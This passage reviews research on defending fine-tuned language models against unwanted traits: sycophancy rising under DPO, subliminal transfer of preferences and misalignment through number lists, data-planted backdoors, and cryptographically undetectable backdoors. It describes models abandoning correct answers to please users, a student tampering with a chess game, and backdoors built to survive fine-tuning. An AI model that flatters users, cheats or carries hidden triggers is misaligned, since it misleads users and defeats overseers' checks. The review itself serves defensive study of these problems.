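A developer who generates the preference data can try to avoid the problem by taking preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, as Blank and colleagues recommend. In practice, this can mean choosing answers from a large pool of models. Tülu 3, another open model, used such a pool, and its sycophancy fell from 11.4 to 7.0 per cent during DPO. When the researchers replaced those answers with delta-learning pairs for the same prompts, sycophancy rose to 27.0 per cent. Swapping the labels is not a useful remedy. It almost eliminated sycophancy in OLMo 3, but accuracy on the full set of test questions fell from 56.3 to 39.3 per cent, partly because the model often ran out of space before it gave an answer.

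A fine-tuning provider usually has to use the customer's data unchanged, so Fel and colleagues kept all of the roughly 125,000 delta-learning pairs and compared ways to change what OLMo 3 7B learned from them. Ideally, the model would keep all of DPO's capability gains without becoming more sycophantic. They measured capability by the final loss on the training pairs and by average accuracy on six benchmarks.

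The baseline was a lower learning rate, which makes the model learn less of everything. A remedy is worth using only if it gives a better trade-off than lowering the learning rate.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Filtering by probe | About the same trade-off as a lower learning rate |
| Reward shaping | About the same trade-off as a lower learning rate |
| Inoculation prompting | About the same trade-off as a lower learning rate |
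| Preventive steering | Moderately better |
| Gradient × Input penalty | Sycophancy near its level before DPO, with nearly all the capability gains |

Reward shaping subtracts a weighted concept score from the reward, giving $r' = r - \lambda s$. In DPO, this changes a pair's margin in proportion to $s(y^+) - s(y^-)$. If the two answers score 0.31 and 0.30 for sycophancy, the correction is only $0.01\lambda$. Fel and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful methods need some visible sign of the behaviour in the data.

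Experiments with visible traits fit that explanation. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's training data, where the preferred answers openly showed the trait. Reward shaping, inoculation prompting and steering during training all reduced the traits substantially, though by different amounts.

### A penalty on relying on sycophancy

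The successful method penalises the model for using sycophancy to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. It is the Gradient × Input penalty from the bird experiment, applied to the DPO margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\nabla_z m \cdot v)\,(z \cdot v)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $z$ is an activation from one of the two answers and $v$ is the sycophancy direction. As before, the penalty multiplies the activation's value along $v$ by a sensitivity, which is now how much the margin changes as the activation moves along $v$. If the margin does not change, the penalty is zero, however strongly the activation represents sycophancy.

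This can work even if no training pair contains sycophancy. If two answers explain how to repair a bicycle, and neither agrees or disagrees with anybody, their activations still have some value along $v$, and the margin may depend on that value. The program can use such a neutral pair to measure and penalise this dependence.

Separate conversations supply the examples of sycophancy. For the run that Fel and colleagues describe in most detail, the pre-DPO model produced 4,706 conversations in which its first answer was correct and the user then objected. It gave in 2,217 times and kept to its answer 2,489 times. The direction $v$ was the difference between the average activations of its replies in the two groups, taken after layer 17 of 32. Because training can move a concept to a new direction, the program recalculated $v$ every ten steps.

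The penalty probably reduced capability only slightly because the sycophancy direction was largely unrelated to the rest of what DPO taught. The cosine similarity between the original direction and the average difference between preferred and rejected answers stayed below 0.1 throughout training. The model also kept representing sycophancy. A newly trained linear probe still detected it perfectly, and the original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931.

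Fel and colleagues then copied five consecutive layers from a model trained with the penalty into one trained with ordinary DPO. This reproduced up to 76 per cent of the penalty's reduction in sycophancy when the last copied layer was the one where the penalty acted or came just after it. Average benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary DPO model's.

It is less clear why this version of the penalty succeeded when others did not. A penalty called Noise makes random changes to the activation, much like the Shuffle penalty from the bird experiment. Both also measure how much the margin depends on $v$, but they gave poor results. Fel and colleagues suggest that Gradient × Input and preventive steering work because they strongly change the direction of the weight updates, though their paper does not establish this. A provider should therefore test the exact penalty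 it plans to use.

The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with penalty strengths between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is weakest for the largest model because ordinary DPO raised its sycophancy less, so there was less to prevent and the measurements were more uncertain relative to the effect.

### How far the result reaches

The penalty stopped sycophancy from rising during DPO, but it was not meant to remove existing sycophancy. In Blank and colleagues' main test, the user said the answer was wrong without suggesting another. When the user instead named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 switched 97.5 per cent of the time before DPO and 96.7 per cent afterwards. Returning the model to its state before DPO would help little in those conversations.

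Yang and colleagues found only small increases during OLMo 3's DPO stage on three other measures of sycophancy:

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Protecting the user's self-image in social questions | 83.9% | 87.9% |

They argue that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, rather than preference training, establish most sycophancy. This is consistent with the sharp rise that Blank and colleagues measured, but it makes the case narrower than a general increase in sycophancy. Fel and colleagues also built their direction from the same kind of conversation they tested on, so their results do not show whether the penalty would reduce flattery or agreement with users' opinions.

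The developer also has to know which behaviour to prevent. In this case, researchers had already noticed the sycophancy, devised a test for it and collected thousands of examples of the model giving in or holding its ground. Those conversations could also have supplied good examples for data mixing, which Fel and colleagues did not include in their comparison. With the penalty, the developer does not need to find sycophancy in the preference data, but does need a direction for the unwanted behaviour.

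The experiments also didn't include an attacker trying to defeat the defence. An attacker could choose a trait for which the provider has no direction, or supply data that reward the behaviour much more strongly than OLMo 3's did. Fel and colleagues trained for one pass through the data (975 steps in the run they describe most fully), and a longer run would give the model more opportunity to learn the behaviour despite the penalty.

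The evidence for the penalty also comes from a company with a commercial interest in it. Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting and changing models from the inside. Goodfire says in *predictive data debugging* that it is building related techniques, from Bhalla and colleagues' work, into its product Silico. Blank and colleagues, at Stanford and Columbia, independently documented the rise in sycophancy and the failure of filtering. Fel and colleagues have published their code, so other groups can test the penalty on behaviours and data they choose.

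## Can these defences stop traits that pass through unrelated data?

The answers that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic were ordinary conversation, but in subliminal learning, a student model can pick up its teacher's trait from lists of numbers alone. A KL penalty reduced this transfer in two sets of experiments, but other kinds of regularization strengthened it.

### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, this student also developed a preference for owls. The control was a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt.

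Results were similar for other animals and trees, and when the training data was code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. One student also became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's mathematical reasoning, although the researchers had kept only correct answers whose reasoning looked aligned.

Filtering by meaning can't catch the trait in such data, because no number in the lists stands for an owl. Cloud and colleagues tried LLM classifiers and also tested whether a model could identify the trait from examples in its prompt. Neither method detected it reliably, and the researchers found no sign of it when they checked many examples by hand. The trait seems to be passed on through slight differences in how often the teacher produces one number rather than another.

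### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough training step on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the subject of the data, provided both models started from the same weights. A short calculation shows the idea. Let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. A step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in proportion to $J^\top J\Delta$, and

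$$\Delta \cdot J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the step never points away from the teacher.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both 0. The model's output on number prompts is $a + b$, and its liking for owls is $b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises its $b$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student then trains only to match the teacher's output on number prompts, and gradient descent raises both of its weights to 0.5. Its number output now matches the teacher's, and it has half of the teacher's liking for owls. In a model with different starting weights, numbers and owls would not share weights in the same way.

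The theorem covers a single small step, so it does not predict how strong a trait will be after thousands of steps.

### What carries the trait

The teacher would have written most numbers in a list with or without its bias. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. Training on those positions alone preserved the transfer of the bias, and leaving them out weakened it. Liu and colleagues measured how much a biased system prompt changed each token's log-probability, and found that five tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the total change in an average sequence. A provider would need to know or guess the teacher's bias to find these positions.

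Bau Lab's earlier *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, and vice versa. Entanglement cannot be the whole explanation, because Schrodi and colleagues later found that traits still transferred when training used only tokens that were not entangled.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the transfer to a single steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They calculated the vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with a trait prompt and with a neutral one. Removing it while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated the transfer, even with the trait prompt in place. Adding it to a model that had no trait prompt produced numbers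 that passed on the trait.

Fine-tuning gave the student a closely aligned vector. When Blank and colleagues reset the student's activations along that vector to the original model's values, more than half of the trait disappeared. In their explanation, the vector makes a model more likely to say "cat" when asked about animals and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. The student learns the vector because it helps predict the numbers, and so also acquires the preference for cats.

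The trait may appear mainly under the system prompt used in training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. With a rank-32 adapter, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9 per cent when the system prompt was empty. A provider who tests with a different system prompt could therefore miss most of the effect.

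### Transfer between model families

Traits pass through number lists much less readily when the teacher and student come from different model families. Liu and colleagues tested every teacher-student pairing of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, using a malicious teacher each time. The Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2 per cent of the time after training on numbers from the Qwen teacher, but no student exceeded 0.83 per cent after training on numbers from another family's teacher.

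A trait can also pass between different model families, though more weakly. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

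*Subliminal Learning Across Models* (draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) reported that traits passed between model families through normal-looking text, even after filtering. Later readers found faint traces of the traits in that text, so a better filter might help there, though it would not help with lists of numbers.

A developer who chooses which model generates its training data can avoid most of this transfer by using a model from a different family than the one being trained, but a fine-tuning provider that accepts customers' data cannot control which model generated it.

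### A KL penalty that is strongest early

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, liminal training, applies the penalty to the answers in the training data at full strength for the first of three passes, then reduces it steadily to zero.

The researchers asked each model about its favourite animal and measured the probability that its answer would begin with the teacher's animal. On number data, ordinary fine-tuning raised this probability by 3.0 percentage points on average, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. On mathematical reasoning, the increase was 3.32 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.85 with liminal training, while the average gain in mathematics accuracy barely changed, from 23.0 to 22.2 points.

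Some results were weaker than these averages. For Gemma-3-4B on reasoning data, the animal's probability still rose by 4.14 points with the penalty, compared with 13.32 without it. Llama-3-8B kept its original preferences better, but gained 7.3 points less in mathematics.

The researchers also compared schedules for the penalty by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on French mathematical reasoning. They wanted the model to learn the mathematics without learning to answer English questions in French. The unwanted trait was visible in the data, so the experiment tests the penalty's timing rather than subliminal learning.

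| KL penalty | Answers in French, average over training | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full in first pass, then falling to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

An early penalty kept much more of the mathematics than a constant one. The French figures are a less fair test of the late penalty because they average over the whole run, including two passes in which that model had no penalty. They therefore don't show how much French remained at the end. The animal results use the same kind of average.

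The first-pass-only result is encouraging because the model then trained for two more passes without a penalty and still mostly answered in English. By contrast, Kaczér and colleagues found that emergent misalignment spread soon after they removed the penalty. Yanagisawa and colleagues do not know why an early penalty works. They also tried to pass on misalignment but could not do so reliably, so their results cover only preferences and style.

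Liu and colleagues tested a KL penalty against misalignment. After training on numbers generated by a malicious teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 29.55 per cent of the time. A constant penalty lowered the rate to 20.06 per cent at a strength of 1 and to 3.57 per cent at a strength of 5.

### Regularization that strengthens the transfer

Feng and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when all its weights were trainable, and 87 per cent of the time when it was trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. A low rank is a form of regularization because it restricts how the weights can change.

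Penalties on the size of the adapter's weights had a similar effect. With a rank-128 adapter, 10,000 examples and no penalty, the student almost never named cats. It named them 78 per cent of the time with an L2 penalty (weight decay), and 80 per cent with an L1 penalty, which pushes small weights to exactly zero.

More data from the same teacher also strengthened the transfer. With 500,000 different examples, students acquired the preference at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times did not have the same effect at high ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples can memorise them one by one, but with many it is simpler to learn the pattern behind them, which includes the teacher's bias. Regularization would also favour the simpler solution.

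This undermines the claim by Nief and colleagues that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They found no transfer under full fine-tuning, but they used 10,000 examples. Full fine-tuning therefore protects a model only when the dataset is small.

Clean data can weaken the transfer. In the related setting with ordinary text, Feng and colleagues replaced some of the biased teacher's answers with clean ones, and the trait weakened at every rank. This also reduced the number of biased answers, so the experiment does not show whether adding clean data without removing any biased answers would help.

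### Do the two results contradict each other?

The two groups constrained different things and measured the outcome differently.

| | Yanagisawa and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they constrained | Output probabilities on the training answers | Rank and size of the weight changes |
| Number lists | 7,500 | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Adapter used on number lists | Rank 8 | Ranks 1 to 256, and full fine-tuning |
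| Learning rate | One fixed value | The value that gave the most transfer in each setting |
| Measure | Probability of opening with the animal's name, averaged over training | Share of answers naming the animal at the end |

A KL penalty acts on the signal itself. For a single training example, it pulls the prediction towards a blend of the taught token and the original model's probabilities. Averaged over many examples from the same teacher, the taught token becomes the teacher's probability $p_T$, and the target is

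$$p = \frac{p_T + \lambda p_0}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If the original model would write a certain number 10 per cent of the time and the biased teacher 14 per cent, the target at $\lambda = 1$ is 12 per cent. The penalty has removed half of the difference that carries the trait.

A limit on the weights leaves that difference in the target and makes the student reproduce it with a small or simple change. If the steering-vector account is right, adding one vector is such a change. Feng and colleagues found some evidence for this when they examined the rank-128 student. The L2 penalty had concentrated the student's update in little more than one direction per weight matrix. When they kept only the strongest direction in each matrix, the student still named cats 72 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent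 for the full update.

The direct preference optimization experiments come closest to a real conflict, because the method's constant $\beta$ sets the strength of a KL penalty. Feng and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model on preference pairs that carried a hidden liking for owls. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer of that liking. But it also made the model better at ranking pairs it had not yet trained on, so the larger $\beta$ may have helped the model learn the data rather than constrained it. At 0.64, the ranking improved further but the transfer weakened.

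The results also depend on the learning rate. Feng and colleagues chose the rate that produced the most transfer, so they measured something close to the worst case. A provider would more likely choose the rate that gives the best predictions on held-out data. When the researchers chose rates that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred more at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank.

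The results are therefore compatible. Yanagisawa and colleagues reduced the transfer by adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which suggests that a provider can use both. But nobody in these studies tested the penalty on hundreds of thousands of examples or searched for the learning rate at which it fails.

An experiment could settle the question by training the same model on the same teacher's data, with and without an early KL penalty, at several ranks and dataset sizes. Each combination would be run at a range of learning rates. The results would include both the highest transfer and the transfer at the learning rate that works best for the task, measured at the end of training. If the penalty lowered both, the choice of which quantity the regularizer constrains would explain the disagreement. If the trait came back with more data or a higher rank, the penalty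 had mostly delayed learning.

### Limiting drift along one trait

Liu and colleagues developed a narrower defence that restrains only the model's movement towards a chosen trait. Before training, the provider writes some system prompts that bring out the trait, some neutral ones, and a set of questions. Each question has several fixed answers, labelled by whether they show the trait. The provider measures the original model's log-probability for every answer under every system prompt, then calculates a list of weights $w$ that combines these log-probabilities into a single score. The score is higher when the model leans towards the trait.

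During training, the program puts the same questions to the student every five steps, without the special system prompts, and calculates how far the score has moved:

$$d(\theta) = w \cdot (\ell_\theta - \ell_{\theta_0})$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the list of the student's log-probabilities for the fixed answers and $\ell_{\theta_0}$ is the original model's. The program then adds a penalty to the loss:

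$$\lambda\Big[\max(0,\ d - \tau)^2 + \max(0,\ -\tau - d)^2\Big]$$

The penalty is zero while the drift stays between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, a range based on how much the original model varies between questions. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the value used in the experiments, and $\tau = 0.5$, a drift of 0.4 adds no penalty and a drift of 2 adds about 0.11.

On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the number lists. Protection varied between the three runs, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The KL penalty matched this result at a strength between 2 and 5, where it lowered accuracy by 8.8 to 12.3 points. This comparison probably overstates the drift limit's advantage, because accuracy here measures how well the student reproduces the teacher's numbers, which a KL penalty directly discourages. The mathematics results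 suggest that the penalty can reduce accuracy less on a useful task.

The drift limit also worked on animal preferences. For example, it reduced Qwen's preference for whales from 48.1 to 0.3 per cent. With two traits at once, it reduced the preference for owls from 21.3 to 1.7 per cent and misaligned answers from 43.1 per cent to zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the preference for owls from 17.8 to 0.6 per cent but lowered accuracy on the number lists by about 4 points.

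The limit may work even if the direction is not exact. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the animal labels before calculating the direction, the limit still cut Qwen's preference for owls from 15.4 to 2.6 per cent. Limiting a random direction perpendicular to the owl direction left the preference at 13.0 per cent. Perhaps restraining the model's answers about animals in general was enough.

The provider still has to name the trait, or something close to it, and supply prompts and labelled answers before training starts. Like a KL penalty, the method also needs an original model without the trait. Liu and colleagues leave open whether it can handle large or unknown sets of traits or an attacker who adapts to it, and whether longer training could get around the fixed score.

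### Skills and backdoors

A system prompt can produce a simple trait such as a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether students could also pick up traits that are harder to prompt for. They trained students on a teacher's number lists, word lists or answers to ordinary instructions, none of which showed the trait.

| What the teacher could do | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
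|---|---|---|---|
| Count letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answer in French if the prompt contains a female name | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Try to cheat in a chess game | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly always |
| Predict a random neural network's outputs ($R^2$) | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The third row is closest to a realistic safety problem. The student had trained only on numbers, but it tampered with a chess game it could not win fairly. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers, or from teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

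Most of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry far more information than the text alone. The letter-counting student learned from text. When a student had only text for the neural-network task, it learned the right answer format but none of the function. The backdoor did pass through text, but the student needed 50 times as many examples and answered in French at most 17.0 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. A customer who uploads text to a fine-tuning service would face the same difficulty. Companies that train a small model to imitate a larger one often use probabilities, so they may be more exposed to this kind of transfer.

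Some of these skills seem to require more than one steering vector. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a vector directly for the neural-network task, and on familiar inputs it matched the student, with an $R^2$ of 0.39. On inputs halfway between the familiar ones, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. A defence that limits drift in a single direction might therefore leave part of a transferred skill in place.

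A drift limit would probably miss the backdoor too, unless the questions used to measure drift included the trigger. The students never answered in French when a prompt had a male name or no name.

The rank at which transfer is strongest also depends on the trait. When Feng and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment, the backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and less well at rank 1, where animal preferences had transferred best. Full fine-tuning on about 90,000 examples did not transfer the backdoor. They used a single teacher, so these ranks may reflect that teacher's rank-8 adapter rather than a general property of backdoors.

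## What can be done when nobody knows which behaviour to look for?

Limiting drift along one trait works only if somebody has named the trait, and other precise defences have a similar requirement. A content filter needs a description of bad examples, and concept ablation, preventive steering and the Gradient × Input penalty need a concept direction. Even selected mixing, which seems more general, requires someone to choose a kind of misalignment in advance, because the provider selects its examples with the help of models deliberately trained to be misaligned in that way.

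A provider can use random mixing or a KL penalty on general text without knowing which behaviour to look for, but neither method targets a particular behaviour. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, random mixing left the taught behaviour in place, and the KL penalty also blocked some harmless learning. A provider that doesn't know the behaviour can't test for it, so it can't tell how strong to make the penalty.

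Securing the training process gives some protection. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties, recommends access controls, tamper-proof logs and records of where training data came from. Such records could show, for example, that another model generated a customer's examples, which might then pass on that model's traits through subliminal learning. But access controls do little against a customer who is entitled to upload data. The report also recommends monitoring models in use and blocking malicious actions, because it may never be possible to be certain that a model is clean.

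### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A general test for planted behaviour would solve the problem, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient test can find every backdoor if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application and get the decision it wants.

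One backdoor construction adds a digital-signature check to an existing classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two models differ. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, but could not efficiently produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

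Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer:

$$\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the first-layer weights $g_i$ at random and trains only the $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks the same but has a secret vector built into it. Adding this vector to the input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the cosines' signs and therefore the classification. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did something similar for a network with one layer of ReLU units.

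The proofs depend on different assumptions:

| Model | What the tester can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| One hidden layer of cosines | All the weights | It is hard to find short vectors in arbitrary high-dimensional lattices |
| One hidden layer of ReLU units | All the weights | Sparse PCA is hard, an assumption linked to the difficulty of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph |

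Recent cryptanalysis does not appear to have overturned any of these assumptions. Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Those standards depend largely on lattice problems, so the lattice assumption seems to have survived. The companies also said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, so the statement does not settle whether those papers affect the assumption.

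The assumption that one-way functions exist is harder to disprove, because breaking particular schemes does not show that every such function can be reversed. The companies did not mention sparse PCA.

Fine-tuning the model may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network gives the same outputs but has so much redundancy that changing any single weight doesn't affect them, so every entry in its gradient is zero. A provider who fine-tuned the model would notice, however, that it had no effect.

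All these constructions require an attacker who controls more than the training data. The signature check requires the attacker to change the model itself, and the other two require control of the random numbers used in training. A provider that starts from its own model and draws its own random numbers prevents both.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

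The simplest case is a linear function, for which

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

for any $r$. To get a trustworthy answer for $x$, the defender picks $r$ at random, asks the model about $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts one answer from the other.

Suppose the correct function is $f(x) = 3x$, with arithmetic modulo 101, so that numbers wrap round to 0 after 100. An attacker has changed the model's answer at $x = 7$ from 21 to 50, which makes it wrong on about 1 per cent of inputs. If the defender picks $r = 40$, they ask the model about 47 and 40. It answers 40 and 19 (141 and 120 modulo 101), and the difference is 21, the correct answer. The method fails only if $r$ is 0 or 7, because the defender then asks about 7 itself.

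In general, if 1 per cent of inputs are corrupted, $x + r$ and $r$ each have a 1 per cent chance of being one of them, so a trial errs at most about 2 per cent of the time. The defender can run five trials with independent values of $r$ and take a majority vote. The vote can go wrong only if at least three trials err, which has a probability of at most about

$$10(0.02)^3(0.98)^2 + 5(0.02)^4(0.98) + (0.02)^5 \approx 0.00008$$

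or 0.008 per cent.

This works because the attacker may choose $x$ but cannot predict $r$. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues earlier proposed averaging the model's answers to inputs close to $x$, but an attacker can defeat that by corrupting the answers to all of those inputs.

The method also depends on wrapping round, because $x + r$ can otherwise fall outside the allowed range when the inputs are ordinary real numbers. For such inputs, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the model at two random points on a line with $x$, each uniformly distributed over the range, and extrapolate from its answers to $x$. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input dimensions $n$, and the defender needs no labelled data. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor proportional to $n$. They have similar methods for polynomials and for some functions of bit strings,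 including shallow decision trees.

The defender has to know that the correct answers nearly follow a rule of the right kind, and language has no such rule. Nobody can calculate the right answer to a medical question from a model's answers to two random prompts. Adding random text to a prompt usually produces nonsense, which has no right answer to subtract. The prompts people write are also a tiny and very uneven sample of all possible text, so a model that is reliable on them can be unreliable on random strings. The majority vote is also a problem, because a question can have many good answers in different words.

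Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that removing an unknown behaviour efficiently requires some structure in the data. If the correct answers follow no pattern, a model's answers to other inputs give no information about a new input, and cleaning the model takes about as much data as training another from scratch. Language has patterns, so this result does not rule out a method for language models. The paper leaves open whether broader classes of real data have suitable structure, and whether access to the weights would help.

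### Backdoors planted through data alone

A customer who can only upload data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor than someone who controls the whole training run. Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that if an attacker can plant a trigger rule purely through the labels of training examples, a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct that rule.

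Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The attacker trains the model on both kinds of input, and it learns to give a particular bad answer when $V(x) = 1$. The finished model is then also a classifier for the trigger, because anyone can check whether it gives the bad answer. If it misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and wrongly gives the bad answer on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, its error rate as a classifier is

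$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x) = 1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x) = 0]$$

For example, if half of all inputs are triggered, and it misses 5 per cent of those and wrongly responds to 2 per cent of the others, the error rate is 3.5 per cent.

The attacker's training procedure is therefore a way to learn the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule about equally well. If no efficient procedure can learn a rule from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way. A secret key does not change this, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

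The proof assumes that the defender can read the weights and knows the training procedure, except for the trigger rule. The rule must affect training only through the labels, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs from that distribution.

That last assumption is the hardest to meet when nobody knows what to look for. Kaneko regards obtaining representative examples as the only remaining barrier, but this is most of the difficulty for a defender who does not know that a backdoor exists. A fine-tuning provider already has triggered examples in the customer's file, but it still has to work out which answers are bad. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

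Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was a large value at one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule. At this small size the rule is not cryptographically secure, so the result shows only that ordinary fine-tuning could not learn it.

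In another experiment, Kaneko used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. Kaneko labelled inputs by whether the backdoored model gave the bad answer, instead of giving the defender ready-made labels. The trigger was one to ten strings, all of which had to appear. The labels from the model's answers worked as well as true ones when there were one or two strings, but with ten, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule accurately even with 10,000 examples. However, Kaneko told the search exactly which bad answer to look for, which a defender who does not know the behaviour could not do.

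According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor enters the model by some route other than labels. In 2024, for instance, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Providers face that risk if they let customers upload adapters or whole models, rather than only data.

### Letting an AI agent choose suspicious features

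A provider could ask an AI agent to look through a model's internal features for any that seem irrelevant to the task, without having to name the unwanted concept. Fel and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays. The task was to recognise a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. The drain is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to spot the treatment instead of the disease.

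The researchers trained on 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. A sparse autoencoder found 12,288 features in the activations of a medical image model, and they kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. A language model, which had not been told about drains, then scored each feature from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be a misleading cue rather than evidence of disease. It scored 38 features at 8 or higher, including features for drains, heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image's border.

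Fel and colleagues turned these features into directions by using them to score 600 other X-rays and comparing the highest-scoring images with the lowest-scoring ones. This gave up to eight directions, and the classifier was penalised for relying on them. They tested the classifier on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four groups. This was 33.3 per cent without a defence and 56.0 per cent after training on data balanced between the four groups. Several penalties using the agent's directions matched or exceeded 56.0 per cent.

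The result is promising, but even 56 per cent is poor accuracy for a medical test. The experiment also relied on knowing the shortcut. The 600 X-rays were balanced for the presence of a drain, and Fel and colleagues chose the penalty's settings using validation patients whose drain status they knew. Neither step would be possible with an unknown shortcut. With only 25 patients in each group, one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, so a small lead over balanced training means little.

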